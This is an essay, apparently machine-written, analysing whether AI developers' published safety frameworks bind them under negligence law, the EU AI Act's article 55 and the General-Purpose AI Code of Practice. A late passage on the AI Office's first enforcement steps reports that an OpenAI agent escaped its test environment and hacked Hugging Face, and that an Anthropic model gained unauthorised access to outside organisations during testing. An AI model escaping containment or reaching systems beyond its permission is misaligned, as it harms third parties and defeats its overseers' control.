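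Ben runs a climbing wall and has a written rule that staff inspect the ropes every week, though no statute requires this. If staff skip the inspections for two months and a rope snaps, injuring Anna, her lawyer will begin with the rule, because it shows that Ben knew ropes wear out and thought weekly checks were practicable. Ben may answer that monthly checks are normal and that he was being unusually cautious. That could be a good defence if the last check had been three weeks ago rather than two months ago.

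France's leading example concerns the oil tanker *Erika*, which broke up off Brittany in December 1999 and polluted a long stretch of coast. The 24-year-old ship was carrying fuel oil for the Total group. Total had a vetting system for inspecting and approving ships before using them, though the law did not require one. The French courts found that Total had applied this system carelessly when it accepted the *Erika*. On 25 September 2012, the Cour de cassation upheld Total's criminal conviction for pollution.

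It also made Total liable to the victims. An international convention directs claims for oil pollution to the shipowner and protects others involved in the voyage, unless they acted recklessly and knew that damage would probably result. The appeal court had allowed Total to rely on this protection, but the Cour de cassation held that it could not, because its conduct had been reckless in this sense.

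Total had taken on the task of checking ships, which put it in a position to prevent the harm, and the courts judged how well it had done that task. They did not require proof that Total had promised the coastal towns it would vet ships, and it had made no such promise. This reasoning fits a safety framework quite well, because a developer that tests its own models for dangerous abilities also takes on the task of finding the danger.

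One objection is that this rewards companies that have no rules. If Total had never vetted ships, it would have had no vetting procedure to apply badly. The objection would be decisive if courts treated every internal rule as the legal minimum. It is weaker if they treat rules only as evidence, and a company can also be negligent for never looking for an obvious danger. Codes have a similarly limited role under recital 20 of the EU's 2005 directive, where they may provide evidence of professional diligence in sectors with specific mandatory requirements.

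### The pledge as evidence after an accident

Suppose that in August a criminal uses the developer's new model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient is injured because her operation is delayed. She has never read the pledge, but that does not matter in negligence because her claim is for the injury, not for a disappointed expectation.

The pledge would help the claimant prove that the developer foresaw this kind of harm and regarded S as a suitable precaution. The test results of 10 June would prove that the developer knew the model had crossed T. Withdrawing the pledge on 20 June would not help the developer much, because the pledge would still be evidence of what the company knew when it wrote it. On this point the claimant is better off than under any theory of binding promises, where the date and form of the withdrawal could decide the case.

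The developer could reply that T was too cautious and that a careful company would have released the model. A court would then have to look beyond the pledge to what other competent developers do, much as German judges asked whether skiers generally accepted the ski federation's rules. All twelve developers in METR's survey promise safeguards for deployed models, so a company that released a dangerous model with none would struggle to argue that this was normal practice. A common practice for a particular threshold is much harder to show, because the companies define their thresholds differently.

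Causation would probably be the main difficulty. The patient must show that safeguards S would have stopped the attack, or at least made it much less likely. If S was a set of filters against biological weapons, it would not have stopped a cyberattack. The developer may also argue that the criminal could have used another company's model, and that the criminal, not the developer, chose to attack a hospital. The criminal's choice is not a complete defence if S was meant to prevent exactly that kind of misuse.

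If she wins, she receives compensation for her injury. In France, the hospital could claim for income it lost during the attack if it proved fault and causation, but in Germany it would first have to show damage to something that § 823(1) protects. Neither claim would force the developer to withdraw the model, although the prospect of many more claims might persuade it to.

Before any accident, negligence gives a claimant very little. In *TotalEnergies*, the associations argued in the alternative that the statements about gas and biofuels damaged the atmosphere by encouraging people to use more of both. The Tribunal judiciaire de Paris rejected this claim because they had not proved that the statements changed anyone's behaviour enough to cause ecological harm. It rejected their ordinary civil liability claim for the same lack of harm. German courts can prohibit conduct that threatens a person's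 health or property, but the claimant has to show a concrete danger to herself. A patient who fears that a model beyond T may one day help someone attack a hospital somewhere would not meet that test.

A statute can remove this obstacle by requiring precautions before harm occurs. In a separate case about TotalEnergies, the Tribunal judiciaire de Paris (2026) held in June that the company's plan for preventing serious environmental harm was incomplete because it left out emissions from burning the oil and gas it sells. The court ordered the company to include those emissions, and TotalEnergies has decided to appeal, as La Tribune's *Devoir de vigilance* (2026) reported. The claimants did not have to show that TotalEnergies had promised such a plan, because a 2017 French law required one.

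## Does the EU AI Act already bind developers to their safety frameworks?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a counterpart for AI to the French law on plans to prevent environmental harm. It requires a developer that offers one of the most capable models in the EU to assess and reduce that model's risks, whether or not the developer has published a pledge. Under the Act, a safety framework matters mainly as evidence that the developer has met this requirement.

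### The duties in article 55

The Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The definition, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks that are specific to the most capable models, could significantly affect the EU market, for instance by harming public health or security, and could spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model has such risks if its developer used more than 10^25 basic calculations to train it. The provider of such a model must

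- evaluate it by state-of-the-art methods, including tests in which people try to make it misbehave,
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level,
- document and report serious incidents, and
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) explains that the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for older ones.

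Article 55 does not mention thresholds or pauses, and its word "mitigate" could cover almost any measure, from adding a filter to cancelling a release. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that spell out how to comply. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

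### What a signatory's framework must contain

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* first requires a signatory to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework. For the main risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and outline the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. In the sample pledge, T would be a tier and S the safeguards for it.

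The signatory must then follow the framework. Under Measure 4.2 of the Code, it may go ahead with developing, marketing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must first make them acceptable, if necessary by withholding or recalling the model. This duty is very close to the sample pledge, although the signatory sets its own test for acceptable risk. It must justify that test and include a safety margin for errors in its assessments.

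Under the Code, a signatory must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that the company is not following it. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, also distinguish whether a framework is adequate from whether the company follows it, and point out that outsiders, and even many employees, cannot easily tell whether it does. The Code also requires the company to record each departure from its framework and the reason for it. Every new version needs a number, a date and an explanation of the changes.

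Finally, the signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving the framework or an update. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The AI Office can therefore see passages that a hospital group or a consumer association might obtain only through a court order.

### Who has signed

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, and xAI, which had signed one chapter.

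| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral AI, IBM, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, ServiceNow, Black Forest Labs, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Dweve, Domyn, Bria AI, Almawave, AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |

Meta is not on the list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It argued that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list either. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign, and some have since dropped off. The safety chapter has little practical effect for many of the remaining signatories because it covers only models with systemic risk. The experts who chaired its drafting assumed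 that only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models.

### Is a signature a promise?

The Code reads like a series of promises, in which signatories "commit" to things and state what they "will" do. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission asks that someone with authority to bind the company sign the form. Because the company sends the form to the AI Office, these promises also have a definite addressee, which the sample pledge lacks.

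However, Paul, Weiss's note *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the Code creates no legally binding obligations and describes itself as guidance on duties that providers already have. A court applying the Belgian or French rules on unilateral undertakings would probably treat that description much like Umicore's disclaimer, as a sign that the signatories did not mean to take on new obligations. Signatories can also withdraw at any time.

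Signing therefore mainly gives a developer a way to prove compliance. Suppose a statute required climbing walls to keep their ropes safe, and the authorities accepted weekly inspections as one way to show this. If Ben signs up to weekly inspections and skips them, he does not break the statute merely by skipping them, but he loses the easiest way to show that his ropes are safe and has to find another.

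Under the second paragraph of *Article 55*, providers can rely on an approved code until the EU has a harmonised technical standard, and those who use neither must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Only companies that meet harmonised standards get a presumption of conformity under the article, so CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes a little too far when it says the Code gives signatories that presumption. In theory, the AI Office could accept that a company had followed the Code and still find that it had not mitigated a risk, though this would be awkward after the Commission had declared the Code adequate.

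Signing the Code has some of the force of a promise. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, and article 101 of the Act requires it to take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine. Leyens's idea of a revocable commitment fits this position quite well, since a company should either follow the Code or openly leave it. The original text of the Act, in RGPD's *Article 56*, allowed the Commission to give a code general validity throughout the EU, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board only confirmed that this Code is an adequate voluntary tool.

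Consumer law might also hold signatories to the Code. Several companies have signed it and no member state imposes it, so it probably counts as a "code of conduct" under the directive on unfair commercial practices. A signatory that told subscribers it followed the Code, and then broke one of the firmer measures, could be liable for misleading them.

### If the developer departs from its framework

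Suppose the developer in the earlier example has signed the Code, and its framework contains T as a tier and S as the safeguards for it. On 1 July it releases a model beyond T without S. In a private lawsuit, the claimant would have to prove that the developer intended to be bound, and to whom, but the AI Office doesn't have to prove either. It can start from the report that a signatory must normally supply by the day of release, which has to explain in detail why the risks are acceptable.

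Article 55 requires a developer to mitigate systemic risks but does not require it to keep its promises. The developer could therefore still avoid a finding that it broke the law by showing that it had reduced the risk in another way, or that T had been too cautious.

Revising the framework first would help the developer less than it would in private law. If it raised T on 20 June, it would have to explain the change to the AI Office, and the new version would still have to be state of the art. The Code defines state of the art as going beyond best practice, which means the methods that providers accept as the best available. If the developer's rivals all apply S at T, a framework without S may fall short even if the developer approved it properly. A signatory must also approve its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. A revision on 20 June would come only eleven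 days before the release, but it is unclear whether the deadline applies to revisions.

The developer would also gain little by withdrawing from the Code, because article 55 would still apply. It would have to show that it complied by other means, for instance by comparing its measures with the Code's. The Commission also warns non-signatories to expect more requests for information and for access to their models. By contrast, it was prepared to treat companies that signed in 2025 as acting in good faith if they needed time to put every measure into practice.

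### The Commission's powers and their first use

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act by demanding documents, evaluating models, restricting their access to the market and imposing fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For a developer with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, much more than the hospital group could hope to recover in damages.

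Earlier in 2026, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that this law mainly postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 53* still lets providers rely on codes of practice to show that they meet their documentation and copyright duties.

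On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about article 55. The Office then looked into two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

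By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). They expected a decision that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies, so it has not yet fined anyone under these rules.

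Both incidents happened during testing, and the Act exempts research and testing that takes place before a model reaches the market. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Commission can act. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The wording of article 55 gives that view some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although neither company intended its tests to reach the real world. If the exemption does apply to the incidents, the Act will support a promise about release, such as the sample pledge, much more than a promise to pause training.

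The AI Office may also lack the staff to check many frameworks closely. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs of the safety chapter had supported expanding the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people. The Office also depends on developers to report what goes wrong. Signatories to the Code have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach once they know their model was involved. Yet Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

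### Promises that remain voluntary

METR (2025) sorted the possible contents of a safety framework into what the Code requires, what California requires, and good practice beyond both. Sorting some common promises in a similar way, assuming that the developer has signed the Code, gives the following result.

| Promise in a published policy | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Test models for severe risks before release | Article 55 requires it, and the Code sets out how |
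| Protect model weights against theft | Article 55 requires adequate protection |
| Release no model beyond T without S | Enforceable if T and S are needed to keep systemic risks acceptable |
| Pause development of a dangerous model | The Code covers development, but the research exemption may apply |
| Publish full risk reports | The AI Office receives them; the public gets summaries at most |
| Delay a model while the company is well ahead of its rivals | Voluntary |
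| Impose no non-disparagement agreements on staff | Voluntary, though EU law separately protects whistleblowers |

The Act also has a narrower territorial reach than the sample pledge, since a developer could satisfy the Commission by keeping a model out of the EU. A company can also separate its legal compliance from its wider policy. OpenAI, for example, uses its Frontier Governance Framework for the first and its Preparedness Framework for the second. The AI Office might not check a promise that appears only in the wider policy.

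California's SB 53 also turns published frameworks into legal duties, but more directly, by requiring large frontier developers to follow their own. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

### Can a private person rely on a breach?

Anyone can complain to the AI Office under article 85 of the Act, and the Office has opened an online tool for complaints. It has separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build products on other companies' models. But complaining does not entitle a person to a decision against the developer, and the Act does not give injured people a claim for damages.

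A consumer association has a better argument, because the Act is on the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. It could ask a national court to stop a breach of article 55 that threatens consumers' collective interests. The developer would reply that article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The association could answer that the legislature added the whole Act to the list without excluding those rules. Both readings are plausible, and a national judge would probably want guidance from the EU Court of Justice before issuing such an order.

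German tort law offers another route under § 823(2) BGB, which makes a person who breaks a statute intended to protect others owe them compensation. This can cover purely financial loss. In a 2023 case against Mercedes-Benz, the Court of Justice held that the EU's approval rules for cars protect individual buyers as well as the environment. German courts then began to compensate people who had bought diesel cars with illegal emissions controls. The hospital group could argue that article 55 likewise protects the customers of an unsafe model.

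The comparison is loose. Each car came with a certificate assuring its buyer that it met EU rules, and the court relied on that link between manufacturer and buyer. A developer instead sends its safety report to the AI Office, and article 55 concerns risks "at Union level", which suggests that the legislature had the public as a whole in mind.
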